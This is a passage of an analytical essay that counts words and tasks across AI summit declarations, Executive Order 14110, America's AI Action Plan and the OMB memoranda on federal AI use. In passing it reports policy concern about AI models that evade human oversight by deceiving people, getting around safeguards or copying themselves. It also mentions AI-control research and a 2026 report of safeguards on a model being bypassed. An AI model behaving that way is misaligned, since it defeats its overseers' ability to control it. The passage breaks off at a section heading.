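All eight uses of "severe" in the AI Seoul Summit ministers' statement are in the safety part or the next steps. The ministers described two kinds of severe risk. One is a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model able or inclined to evade human oversight, for example by getting around safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The Bletchley governments had referred more vaguely to biotechnology and issues of control. Governments described the dangers in more detail at Seoul than at any other summit in the series, but a search for "catastrophic" alone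 would make the catastrophic-risk framing appear to vanish after Bletchley.

They also promised to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe unless someone took precautions. Together they would also define the capabilities that could create such risks. They aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, which was less than nine months away in France. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, put this promise first and did not mention innovation and inclusivity until its third bullet point.

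Fairness had dropped out by then. The ministers' list of principles for safety and security covers transparency, interpretability, explainability, privacy, accountability, human oversight and data protection. Most of these were on Bletchley's list, but the ministers did not carry over human rights, fairness, ethics or bias mitigation from it. Fairness is also missing from their section on inclusivity, which mentions human rights as something AI could help to protect. Their only other reference to human rights is to human rights law, in a sentence that also names the Chemical Weapons Convention.

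### What the Paris signatories kept

The Paris signatories affirmed six priorities. The first is AI accessibility, and the second is that AI be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", which makes safety one of seven adjectives. The other four concern innovation, work, sustainability and international cooperation. The actions they announced reflect these priorities. Founding members had launched a platform and incubator for public interest AI, and observatories were planned to study AI's energy use and its effects on jobs.

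The Paris signatories dealt with the earlier summits in one sentence. In the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada, they commended Bletchley and Seoul as "essential" to international cooperation on AI safety and added that "we note the voluntary commitments launched there", which is weaker than renewing those commitments. They did not mention thresholds, severe risks or weapons, even though the Seoul ministers had wanted proposals in time for Paris. Officials may have prepared some, but none appear in the final statement.

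The single use of "risks" concerns "information integrity", which covers problems such as disinformation. The Bletchley governments also worried about deceptive content but did not treat it as the gravest danger. The count of four for "safety" also overstates how much the text discusses it. One use is in the Bletchley summit's name, one is in the praise for past cooperation, one is in a list of subjects for "global reflection", and one is in the phrase "Trust and Safety", which technology companies often use for content moderation.

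Last-minute editing slightly weakened the text in at least one place. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a draft circulated three days before the summit, had the participants working "towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the final statement they only took note of discussions in other forums. The change doesn't affect any row of the table.

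The ethicists Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, welcomed a shift away from "AI safety" rhetoric that they described as focused on existential threats, particularly at Bletchley. The table clearly shows the shift away from safety. However, the word "existential" does not appear in the Bletchley Declaration, and mentions of fairness or bias did not replace those of safety at Paris.

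### Fairness words and inclusion words

Fairness vocabulary disappears after Bletchley, while inclusion language becomes more frequent by Paris. The combined rate for the table's two inclusion rows rises from 7.0 uses per 1,000 words at Bletchley to 10.1 at Paris. Nearly all of the growth comes from references to digital divides, since "inclusive" is no more common at Paris than at Bletchley. The rise isn't steady, as the combined rate is 8.8 in the Seoul leaders' text and 5.1 in the ministers' text.

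Fairness language therefore "gave way to" inclusion language only in the sense that the first ended while the second grew. Inclusion language was already far more common than fairness language at Bletchley, so the drafters did not visibly swap one for the other. Some of Bletchley's inclusion language also had little to do with the public. One of its six uses of "inclusive" describes a research network on frontier safety, and another describes a dialogue among governments and international bodies.

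Counting fairness and inclusion terms together would hide the change between the summits. The fairness rate falls from 1.8 at Bletchley to zero at Paris, while the inclusion rate rises by more than two-fifths. The combined rate rises modestly, from 8.8 to 10.1. A reader who saw only the combined rate would conclude that the summits had remained committed to the people harmed by biased systems, but the Paris declaration does not mention bias.

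The distinction between access and equal treatment also has legal consequences. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the EU's AI Act addresses access to AI's benefits mostly through nonbinding provisions. For equal treatment, the Act uses stronger tools, including a high-risk classification for certain uses, assessments of the effect on fundamental rights, and rules on data. A government that replaces a promise about bias with one about access may therefore be moving to a problem that lawmakers address with fewer binding duties.

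The Seoul ministers mentioned "vulnerable groups" once, as people who should share in the benefits of AI, and did not describe how AI might harm them or how they could complain. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) warns about this pattern across national policies, where inclusion terms appear more often than before but naming a group can create the impression that somebody has dealt with its problems. It recommends enforceable obligations, funding, oversight and routes to redress, none of which a summit declaration can easily provide.

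### Results from other word lists

The ranking changes with a broader list of rights words: "human rights", "privacy", "fairness", "bias", "discrimination" and any word for equality, including "inequalities" and "equitably". The rates are then 5.3 at Bletchley, 2.9 for the Seoul leaders, 2.3 for the Seoul ministers and 6.3 at Paris. By this measure, Paris uses rights language the most of the four texts, the opposite of what the narrow fairness row suggests.

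The Paris lead depends on one word, "inequalities". The signatories wrote of the need to "narrow the inequalities and assist developing countries", which counts here as inclusion language. Without that word, the Paris rate drops to 5.0 and Bletchley is ahead again. The difference is too small to show much either way. A more reliable finding is that the Paris signatories kept general human rights terms and added gender equality, but dropped the more specific words for unfair treatment by a machine. They also dropped "privacy", which had appeared once in each of the three earlier texts.

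Borrowing a published keyword list doesn't solve the problem. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists AI ethics keywords in groups on governance, bias and fairness, discrimination, and privacy and power. Searching for them as exact phrases gives one match at Bletchley, five in each Seoul text and four at Paris. Bletchley has the fewest matches even though it is the only text that mentions fairness and bias. Researchers write "AI fairness" and "algorithmic bias", but the Bletchley drafters wrote "fairness" and "bias mitigation", which an exact search misses. Every match comes from the general phrases "AI governance", "responsible AI" and "trustworthy AI". *Text as Data* (2017), a guide to the automated analysis of political texts, warns that such methods are "no substitute for careful thought".

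Word counts also help test the claim that the summits turned toward innovation. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI's leading figures talk, presents Seoul as the place where governments added innovation to the agenda and Paris as the point where the turn from safety became a consensus. The account of Seoul is roughly right. The rate for "innovation" more than doubles between Bletchley and the Seoul Declaration, although the Bletchley governments had already recommended a "pro-innovation" approach. The rate does not rise again at Paris, where the big change is the loss of risk vocabulary.

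This fits poorly with the hypothesis that both older framings lost to innovation. The declarations up to Seoul give some support to the shift hypothesis, since language about fairness disappeared while language about severe risk became more specific. At Paris, language about catastrophic risk disappeared too, and language about digital divides and development grew. The Paris signatories wanted innovation "to thrive", along with industrial recovery and growth, but they also wanted to avoid market concentration, and a word count cannot show which of these mattered most to them.

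### The New Delhi declaration

Ninety countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development endorsed the AI Impact Summit declaration of 19 February 2026. They included the United States and the United Kingdom, neither of which had signed at Paris. The official text does not contain the words "risk" or "safety", as Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis reported. It also does not contain "safe", "harm" or "frontier", or the words "rights", "fairness", "bias" and "privacy".

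The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft dated nine days before the final text, already lacked both words, so nobody removed them in those last nine days. The draft is a revised version, according to its cover note, so earlier drafts may have been different.

The closest the Delhi declaration comes to a passage on safety is a section of about 100 words called "Secure and Trusted AI". Bologa quoted it as stating that potential security aspects "remain important", but the official wording is more cautious, saying only that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects" remains important. In a very similar sentence, the Bletchley governments had said that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". The Delhi text may or may not have drawn on Bletchley's, but it refers to "security aspects" instead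 of "risks" and calls understanding them important rather than urgent. It also recommends industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions, and policy frameworks that "enable innovation".

This gives the renaming hypothesis a little support, because testing a model for dangerous weaknesses could count as security work. The declaration also describes a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices. But the endorsing governments did not say which dangers the tools were meant to address, so the text does not show whether the Seoul ministers' concerns about weapons and deceptive models persisted.

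The table's inclusion rows are misleading for New Delhi. They contain only zeros, yet the declaration begins with the belief that AI's benefits should be "shared by humanity", and its first section after the preamble is about affordable AI resources for all countries. The drafters preferred other words, such as "access", which appears six times, compared with once in the four earlier texts combined. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), a commentary by Konstantinos Komaitis, describes the declaration as promoting "inclusive AI", which is a reasonable paraphrase even though the word "inclusive" never occurs. Komaitis also found no specific commitments on systemic bias or the misuse of surveillance.

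The innovation row, by contrast, obscures a shift in emphasis from inventing AI to getting people to use it. New Delhi's rate of 3.4 is only slightly below that of Paris, but "adoption" appears six times in the New Delhi declaration, five of them about spreading the use of AI, and never in the Paris declaration.

A policy can promote both access and adoption without doing much for fairness. Writing the day before the declaration, Sinha (2026) argued in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* that the Indian government had reduced equitable AI to better access to data and infrastructure for domestic companies. He cited an Internet Freedom Foundation analysis of the summit program, which found that the theme of "democratization" had not created more room for subjects such as privacy and non-discrimination, and the declaration had the same gap.

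"Voluntary" appears ten times in the Delhi declaration, once in the Paris Statement and never in the three earlier texts. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation*, which summarizes an essay by Marília Maciel, treats the reliance on non-binding wording as a retreat from even modest ambition. The declarations' legal status had not changed, but the Bletchley governments wrote "we resolve", while the Delhi governments mostly wrote "we take note", referring to charters, playbooks and platforms that each country could choose whether to use.

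## Counting the tasks in Executive Order 14110 and the AI Action Plan

Executive Order 14110 consists mostly of instructions from Biden to named officials, often with deadlines, whereas summit declarations assign almost no tasks to anyone. Counting the Order's instructions gives a rough picture of how Biden divided his officials' time. Several groups have done this and reached different results, largely because their methods differ.

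### How Stanford reached 150 requirements

The most detailed count is a public spreadsheet built by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) with two other Stanford groups. Each row gives one requirement's text, policy area, responsible official and deadline, along with any evidence that the official had carried it out. The researchers separated time-boxed requirements from ongoing ones, which call for regular or continuous action, and open-ended ones, which have no target date.

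Deciding where one requirement ends and the next begins takes judgment. The rows mostly follow the Order's numbered sub-paragraphs, but the researchers counted the reporting rules on foreign customers of cloud providers as one requirement, although the rules have three numbered parts. They also split an instruction about visas into three requirements, and in each the Secretary of State only has to "consider" a step.

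Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023), published less than three weeks after Biden signed the Order, counted 150 requirements. Of these, 23 (15%) dealt with safety standards and testing, critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Another 21 (14%) dealt with bringing AI specialists into the federal government. The sections on safety, innovation and the government's own use of AI together contained about two thirds of the requirements.

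A large number of tasks does not always mean a high priority. The researchers suggested that hiring took so many instructions partly because federal hiring is complicated and fixing it requires many small steps. By the same reasoning, a subject with few tasks may have needed only a few.

Whether safety or civil rights has more tasks depends on how the safety tasks are grouped, so advocates on either side could accurately cite the spreadsheet. The researchers counted 23 safety tasks by combining three policy areas that the spreadsheet labels separately: critical infrastructure and cybersecurity (nine tasks), safety standards (eight) and weapons threats (six). All 14 tasks in Section 7 carry one label, equity and civil rights, so civil rights has fewer tasks than the three safety areas combined but more than any one of them. A chart caption in the Stanford article lists government hiring and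 civil rights as the biggest policy areas.

The 23 tasks are also an imperfect measure of catastrophic-risk framing. They include the Treasury's report on cybersecurity in banks, which has little to do with catastrophe. They leave out two tasks on whether published federal data could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, because the researchers filed those under the protection of federal data.

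### Which section has the most tasks

The Stanford article's text describes Section 4, on safety, as the order's largest section, but a chart caption names Section 5, on innovation, and Section 10, on government. The spreadsheet shows that the text is wrong, with 36 rows for Section 5 and 30 for Section 4. If the three sections together contain about 100 requirements, as the two-thirds figure implies, Section 10 has about 34 and Section 4 ranks third.

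However, the innovation section's lead depends on how finely the counter divides the instructions. *EO on AI*, a task list by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, has only 112 entries.

| Section of the Order | Stanford HAI | Public Citizen |
|---|---|---|
| 4, safety and security | 30 | 28 |
| 5, innovation and competition | 36 | 18 |
| 6, workers | 6 | 5 |
| 7, equity and civil rights | 14 | 12 |
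| Whole Order | 150 | 112 |

Public Citizen counted half as many innovation tasks as Stanford because it merged tasks that Stanford listed separately. For example, Stanford has five rows for the Energy Department's work on the electric grid, climate and scientific models, and Public Citizen has one. Safety is the largest section on Public Citizen's list. The two counts of safety and civil rights tasks are much closer. Both lists have a little more than twice as many tasks for safety (Section 4) as for civil rights (Section 7), so that ratio is more reliable than any ranking of the sections.

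A third count comes from the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. In *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, Harris and Jaikaran (2023) found "more than 100 specific actions" for over 50 federal bodies. They counted 27 in Section 4, fewer than Stanford did, because their tables list only tasks with an explicit product and a due date. Exactly 27 of Stanford's 30 safety tasks have deadlines.

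### Deadlines for safety and for civil rights

According to Stanford HAI, 90% of the tasks in the safety section had deadlines, compared with 64% in the civil rights section. The researchers thought the high figure for safety might reflect the White House's sense of urgency.

These percentages represent 27 of 30 safety tasks and nine of 14 civil rights tasks in the spreadsheet. With so few civil rights tasks, a few cases can change the percentage substantially. Two of the five undated ones went to bodies that Biden only encouraged to act, one to a pair of financial regulators and the other to a board that deals with access for disabled people. Excluding those two raises the civil rights figure to 75%. The innovation section's figure is 72%, the same as for the Order as a whole, so safety is the unusual section.

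The safety deadlines were also shorter. All those that ran from the day Biden signed the Order were 270 days or less. Three of the civil rights tasks had a year: the report on AI in criminal justice, a review of the government's capacity to investigate police abuses that involve AI, and the guidance on hiring by federal contractors.

Deadlines probably made some practical difference. The Stanford group's earlier research on AI-related orders found that officials were considerably more likely to carry out tasks with deadlines, or at least to leave public evidence of doing so, than tasks without them. The deadlines are therefore better evidence than the task count for the view that Biden gave safety more weight than civil rights. The Order's use of its strongest legal power for large models is also consistent with that view.

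### How many tasks officials completed

Stanford HAI's researchers counted a task as implemented only if they found public evidence apart from the White House's own fact sheets. *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) covers the 21 tasks due within 90 days that the White House described as complete. The researchers confirmed 11, judged eight to be in progress and could not confirm the other two. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* reports that by the 180-day mark they could confirm 49 of 69 tasks, or 71%.

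Civil rights tasks did at least as well as safety tasks in these checks. The safety section had twelve tasks due within the first 180 days, and the civil rights section had five. The researchers confirmed that seven of the safety tasks were complete and judged the other five to be in progress. They confirmed four of the five civil rights tasks, all except a set of tips on recruiting police staff with technical skills. The Labor Department was also six months early in publishing its guidance on hiring by contractors.

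Secrecy accounts for part of the difference. The Commerce Department did not reveal which AI companies had to report under the Defense Production Act, so the researchers could not mark that task as complete. Many civil rights tasks ended in a public document, which is easy to check. Even so, the results do not suggest that officials neglected Section 7 while working on Section 4.

The researchers last updated task statuses in June 2024, before eight safety deadlines fell on 26 July. That day, Axios (2024) reported further results, including new frameworks for managing generative AI risks and a report on tools against harmful synthetic content. Trump revoked the Order in January 2025, before the last of its deadlines.

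### Sorting the Action Plan's 103 recommendations

The tasks in America's AI Action Plan can be counted the same way, because the White House listed "Recommended Policy Actions" under each heading. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the three "pillars" that make up the plan's body: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. They contain 30 headings and 103 actions. One action, on building and updating national security evaluations, appears word for word under two headings, so 102 are distinct.

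None of the Plan's actions has a deadline, so by Stanford's definitions it contains no time-boxed requirements, whereas the Order contained 108. The closest thing to a timetable is a recommendation that agencies and researchers meet at least twice a year to discuss how to test AI systems.

Each heading is classified under the framing that fits the main harm or benefit in its opening paragraph. The actions under it get the same framing unless their own text gives a different purpose, and each action is counted once. The innovation framing includes national advantage, so it covers measures to keep advanced chips from rivals. Actions that fit none of the three framings are counted under general security and reliability, jobs, or speech.

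| Framing or group | Headings, with number of actions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Red tape (5); open models (5); adoption (4); manufacturing (2); AI-enabled science (4); datasets (5); science of AI (1); interpretability and control (3); evaluations (2 of 5); government adoption (6); defense adoption (5); protecting AI innovations (1); permitting (7); electric grid (4); semiconductors (2); infrastructure workforce (6); AI exports (1); international bodies (1); chip export controls (2); chipmaking controls (1); allied controls (4) | 71 |
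| Catastrophic risk | National security risks in frontier models (3 of 4); biosecurity (3) | 6 |
| Rights and fairness | Synthetic media in the legal system (3) | 3 |
| General security and reliability | Evaluations (3 of 5); high-security data centers (2); infrastructure cybersecurity (3); secure-by-design AI (2); incident response (3); frontier models (1 of 4) | 14 |
| Jobs | American workers (6) | 6 |
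| Speech | Free speech and American values (3) | 3 |

Only three actions fall outside the group assigned to their heading. Two of the five actions on evaluations count as innovation, because one is meant to help researchers bring new systems to market and the other to "promote the development of AI". One of the four actions on frontier models counts as general security because it concerns backdoors and foreign influence in rivals' AI systems.

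Innovation accounts for 69% of the Plan's actions, while the Order's section on innovation and competition held 24% of the requirements Stanford counted. This comparison overstates the change, because the Plan's innovation group includes the government's own adoption of AI, which the Order covered in Section 10. Adding all of Section 10 would bring the Order's share to a little under half. The increase is still large, as the double-loss hypothesis predicts.

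### Two hard cases

Someone sorting by subject could reasonably move the three actions under the heading on interpretability, control and robustness to the catastrophic risk category. Interpretability research tries to explain why a model produces a given output. The White House recommended a research program on interpretability and "AI control systems" under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the military's office for advanced technology. Safety researchers use "AI control" for methods that stop a model from doing damage even if it works against the people supervising it.

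The White House justified the research differently, writing in the opening paragraph that officials cannot easily predict how advanced AI will behave, which makes it hard to use "where lives are at stake". Breakthroughs, it wrote, would let the country use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in national security. The stated benefit is wider military use, so the actions count as innovation under the rule, although a laboratory that received the money might do the same experiments if the stated aim were to reduce catastrophic risk. Counting the actions under catastrophic risk instead would raise that total from six to nine.

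The second case concerns deepfakes in court. The White House warned that people could use fake evidence "to attempt to deny justice to both plaintiffs and defendants". It recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) consider turning a deepfake evaluation program into a formal guideline. It also asked the Justice Department to issue guidance to agencies that hold hearings and to comment on proposed changes to the federal rules of evidence.

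This harm resembles those in the Blueprint in that a person could lose a case unfairly because of AI. But the unfairness would come from someone forging evidence, not from an automated system judging people, and no group would be at a particular disadvantage. The three actions count as rights and fairness here under a generous reading of the definition, which includes unfair decisions about people. Under a stricter reading, the Plan has no rights-and-fairness actions.

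### The same Plan under Stanford's labels

Sorting the tasks by subject, as Stanford did, gives a very different result for safety. Stanford's three safety areas covered standards and testing, infrastructure and cybersecurity, and weapons threats. The Plan's closest equivalents are its headings on evaluations, infrastructure cybersecurity, secure-by-design AI, incident response, frontier models and biosecurity, which contain 20 actions. Adding interpretability and control brings the total to 23, the same number Stanford found in the Order. Safety's share of all tasks rises from 15% in the Order to between 19% and 22% in the Plan.

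Much of the technical work that Biden ordered in the name of safety has a counterpart that Trump's officials recommended in the name of security or reliability, which is the best support in either count for the renaming hypothesis. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), known until 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute, has a role in 17 of the AI Action Plan's 103 actions.

Counted the same way, civil rights requirements fall from 14 in the Order to none in the Plan. The Plan also does not preserve the legal duty on developers of the largest models to give the government their test results. It recommends that CAISI test frontier systems "in partnership with" their developers, but does not suggest that developers must agree.

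### Frontier models and biosecurity

The AI Action Plan acknowledges in its section on frontier models that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", and names cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Executive Order 14110's definition of a dual-use foundation model lists three dangers: these two and a model's evasion of human control through deception, which the Plan's section does not mention.

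The White House also gave a reason for testing that the Order had not emphasized. It argued that because American companies are ahead, the risks in their models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. Testing an American model is therefore partly a way to learn about future Chinese ones. The other recommendations under this heading are to recruit leading AI researchers into government, keep national security tests up to date, and examine rivals' systems for hidden weaknesses.

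The Plan goes further than the Order on biosecurity. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous pathogen. The Order made this screening a condition of federal life-science funding, but a supplier's own attestation could be enough to meet it. The Plan would extend the condition to every institution that receives federal funding for scientific research. It calls for enforcement mechanisms "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", and for suppliers to share data about customers who may be fraudulent or malicious.

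The administration would have had little reason to tighten these rules if it had seen catastrophic risk as merely an excuse for regulation. The count of six actions doesn't reflect this because it gives the DNA rule the same weight as a recommendation to recruit researchers.

### Rights in the Action Plan

The second heading of the first pillar is about free speech and "American values". The White House wanted federal agencies to buy large language models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". It also wanted NIST to revise its guidance on AI risk, and CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

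The AI Action Plan's heading on free speech concerns a right, but it has little in common with the Blueprint's concerns because the harm it addresses is a model that gives politically slanted answers. "Bias" appears once in the plan's three pillars and refers to ideology, a sign of how far the vocabulary has moved.

"Civil liberties" also appears once, in the White House's statement that the United States must build the world's best scientific datasets while "ensuring civil liberties, privacy, and confidentiality protections". None of the five actions under the same heading is specifically about civil liberties, although some would keep restricted data in secure computing systems. "Discrimination" and "civil rights" do not appear in the three pillars. The only reference to surveillance is a complaint that Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards for it.

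One recommendation could weaken existing consumer protections. The White House called for a review of all Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden, to make sure they did not rest on theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". The review would also look for past orders and settlements to change or set aside. Biden had encouraged the commission to consider using its powers to protect consumers and workers from harms involving AI.

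AGORA's copy begins at the first pillar, so these word searches do not cover the introduction. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), a separate audit of the Plan, also counted 103 tasks, so the omission does not affect the total. The White House introduces the Plan on its website by saying that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and promises that winning will bring "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security".

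### The administration's reasons and the response

Trump's officials presented regulation as a threat to American leadership. According to the Plan, Biden's Order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", and AI was too important "to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". In a press release reproduced on a mailing list (White House, 2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning the AI race "non-negotiable". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said the country also had to "center American workers and avoid Orwellian uses of AI".

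Before writing the Plan, the administration asked the public what actions were needed to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to keep burdensome requirements from hampering private companies. R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, a favorable analysis by a free-market think tank, quotes the request. The administration received more than 10,000 comments, and the Plan, like the Blueprint, closely matches the question behind it.

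Companies and business groups welcomed the Plan, and the American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents, holds a collection of their supportive statements. Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, liked the Plan's focus on "the positive benefits of AI", and the Business Roundtable supported its work on infrastructure and permits. Axios (2025) described the Plan as a "green light" for industry to move as fast as it wanted.

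Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and civil society groups, had a more mixed response. It credited the Plan with "significant strides" on adoption and innovation, and approved of its recommendations for responding to AI failures and sharing information about vulnerabilities. But it found that the Plan did less about other risks, such as models that state falsehoods or lead users to treat them as human. These problems arise in everyday products and don't fit in a section on weapons or one on free speech.

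### What agencies had done by late 2026

The Wilson Center, a Washington research institution, checked public evidence for each of the Plan's 103 recommendations as of 27 August 2026. It judged that the administration had produced a complete public result for seven, partly implemented 54 and begun work on nine. It could not verify the other 33. GovCIO Media's *One Year Later*, which counts "more than 90" actions in the Plan, also reported that several had become working programs.

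These figures are not directly comparable with Stanford's 71% for the Order, because that percentage covers only tasks that were already due and that the White House had described as complete, while the Wilson Center audited the whole Plan. Still, a third of the Plan's actions had left no public trace after 13 months, which is roughly what one would expect from Stanford's earlier findings about tasks without deadlines.

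Progress on deregulation is easy to document. The White House science office asked the public in September 2025 which regulations held AI back. In December Trump signed an order on challenging state AI laws, and in January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to fight them in court. Physical infrastructure has moved more slowly. Agencies had chosen federal sites for data centers and admitted some projects to a fast-track permit process, but the Wilson Center found no completed data centers, new power supplies or measurably shorter permit times that it could attribute to the Plan. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications to its AI export program but had not publicly named any priority export packages.

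The record on catastrophic risk is uneven. CAISI published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It also published a preliminary assessment, conducted with Britain's AI Security Institute, of how well a third, Kimi K3, could hack. The Wilson Center regarded this work as evidence of a working testing program, though the public record did not show how agencies used the findings.

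DNA screening was the one subject on which the Plan had asked for more than Biden's Order, but the stricter rules had not appeared. Auditors found neither the new enforcement mechanisms nor the system for sharing information about suspicious customers, although they acknowledged that some work might be secret. The 2024 screening framework still governed federal life-science funding. That framework came from Biden's Order and relies on suppliers' attestations.

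Events in 2026 also pushed the administration to take security steps that the Plan had not set out. In June, after partners of the AI company Anthropic reported ways around the safeguards on its Mythos and Fable system, the government imposed a temporary export control that limited access for "non-US persons". The control fit awkwardly with the Plan's recommendation to export American models to allies. Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, judged that the Plan's emphasis on national security had proved prescient, but that the White House's handling of security vulnerabilities had "veered" from it.

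An executive order that year set up a voluntary framework for new models. *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, an article on the conservative media site NewsBusters, quotes Sacks welcoming a change from a 90-day period to a 30-day one. He argued that the shorter period would let AI companies comply "without delaying new model releases".

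## What was withdrawn, kept and renamed in 2025

President Trump's officials spent the six months before they published the AI Action Plan going through Biden's AI policies, cancelling some and rewriting or renaming others. The plan set out what they wanted to do next. Several of the Biden policies exist in an old and a new version, so readers can compare them to see which words and duties the new officials removed.

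### The reasons for revoking Executive Order 14110

Trump gave no reason specific to AI when he revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. But after the list of revocations in Order 14148, the White House told agency heads to "end Federal implementation of unlawful and radical DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also told two senior advisers to review everything the government had done under the revoked orders.

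The list of withdrawn orders includes Executive Order 14091, which Biden signed in 2023 to promote racial equity. Friedler and Selbst (2025) point out in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* that Biden's officials had taken their legal definition of algorithmic discrimination from that order. Order 14110 contained the definition of a dual-use foundation model. By withdrawing both orders on the same day, Trump removed a central legal term from each of the two framings, rights and fairness and catastrophic risk.

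Trump initially kept Biden's Executive Order 14141 on building AI infrastructure, including data centers, which Biden had signed on 14 January 2025. Trump's list of revoked orders omits it, although the list includes an order signed two days later. According to notes in the U.S. Code, Trump revoked the infrastructure order on 23 July, the day he released the Action Plan and six months after he revoked Biden's order on AI safety and civil rights.

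Trump gave reasons related to AI in Order 14179, three days after the first revocations. In the Federal Register text, he wrote that the country needed AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and that existing policies were barriers to innovation. The complaint about ideological bias was about the rights-and-fairness side of Biden's policy. Trump did not argue that warnings about weapons or uncontrollable models were exaggerated, and Order 14179 uses the word "safe" only when citing the title of Biden's order. By December 2025 his explanation was entirely about industry. In the order on a national AI framework, also in the Federal Register, he described what he had revoked as "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry".

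Order 14179 also set up the review of work done under Biden's order. Three presidential advisers had to identify any action that was or might be an obstacle to American AI dominance, and agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind it where the law allowed. Until agencies could make those changes, they had to grant any exemptions the existing rules permitted. A program could therefore survive if it helped American companies or did not hinder them.

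The reporting duty for developers of the largest models, Biden's strongest tool against catastrophic risk, ended. It was easy to remove because it depended on the order. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports regular and remained in force without the order, but had not finished it when Trump took office.

### From two categories of government AI to one

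Federal agencies use AI for purposes as varied as detecting invasive bullfrogs and estimating veterans' risk of suicide. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for this use. Under Biden, it issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as memorandum M-24-10. Trump gave OMB 60 days to revise the memorandum. OMB took 70 days and replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025).

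The 2024 memorandum had turned parts of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights into binding instructions. Friedler and Selbst compared the two texts and found that some sentences on testing appear in both. Friedler co-wrote the Blueprint and contributed to the memorandum, so she has some interest in showing that they had a lasting effect, but the shared wording supports her on this point.

Under M-24-10, AI was *rights-impacting* if an agency used its output as a principal basis for a decision that significantly affected someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to important services. It was *safety-impacting* if its output could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Agencies had to follow nine minimum practices for both kinds of AI and six more for rights-impacting AI.

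In M-25-21, OMB merged the two categories into *high-impact* AI, with a single list of seven practices. The new definition still starts with civil rights, civil liberties and privacy, and covers housing, credit and employment, but it no longer includes climate or the environment.

| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Required, in conditions close to real use | Required, with a plan that reflects expected real-world outcomes |
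| Discrimination | Check for proxies, compare performance across demographic groups and reduce harmful disparities | Describe any data on protected classes, plan for harms such as unlawful discrimination and monitor for breaches of civil rights law |
| Notice | Tell people about AI that is likely to affect them, and about adverse decisions that result from it | No general duty |
| Appeal | Human consideration where practicable, for rights-impacting AI | Human review and a chance to appeal when appropriate, for all high-impact AI |
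| Opting out | Offer a human alternative where practicable | No general duty |
| Public input | Consult affected communities | Offer a way to submit feedback where appropriate |
| AI that fails the requirements | Stop using it | Stop using it |

Both versions allow waivers, and neither requires intelligence agencies to follow the minimum practices. In 2025 OMB added an exemption for small, temporary pilot programs. Notice and the option to opt out remain only in that exemption, under which agencies should offer them to participants "when possible".

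In both its 2024 and 2025 memoranda, OMB presumes that software an agency uses to flag suspicious benefit claims needs safeguards. Under the 2024 rules, the agency had to check whether an attribute such as a claimant's ZIP code was a proxy for race, and whether the software was less accurate for some groups than for others. It generally had to tell claimants when AI had led it to treat a transaction as fraudulent, but it did not have to let them opt out, because OMB had exempted fraud detection from that requirement. The 2025 rules still require the agency to test the software, assess its effects on civil rights and offer an appeal when appropriate, but no longer require it to tell claimants that AI was involved.

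The appeal duty is wider in one respect, because it now covers systems that OMB would once have classed only as safety-impacting. Other changes make the safeguards easier to avoid. OMB lists uses that it presumes need them, and the 2025 list omits most uses in education, as well as emotion detection, election systems and child custody decisions. Some of these uses could still meet the general definition, but an agency now has to decide that itself. Under Biden, only an agency's Chief AI Officer could decide that a listed use did not need the safeguards, after a documented risk assessment. Under Trump, another official can decide this and notify the Chief AI Officer in writing.

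Agencies also got more time. Under Biden, they had to meet the minimum practices by 1 December 2024, seven weeks before he left office. The new memorandum gave them until April 2026 to document that they had done so.

### How the wording on discrimination changed

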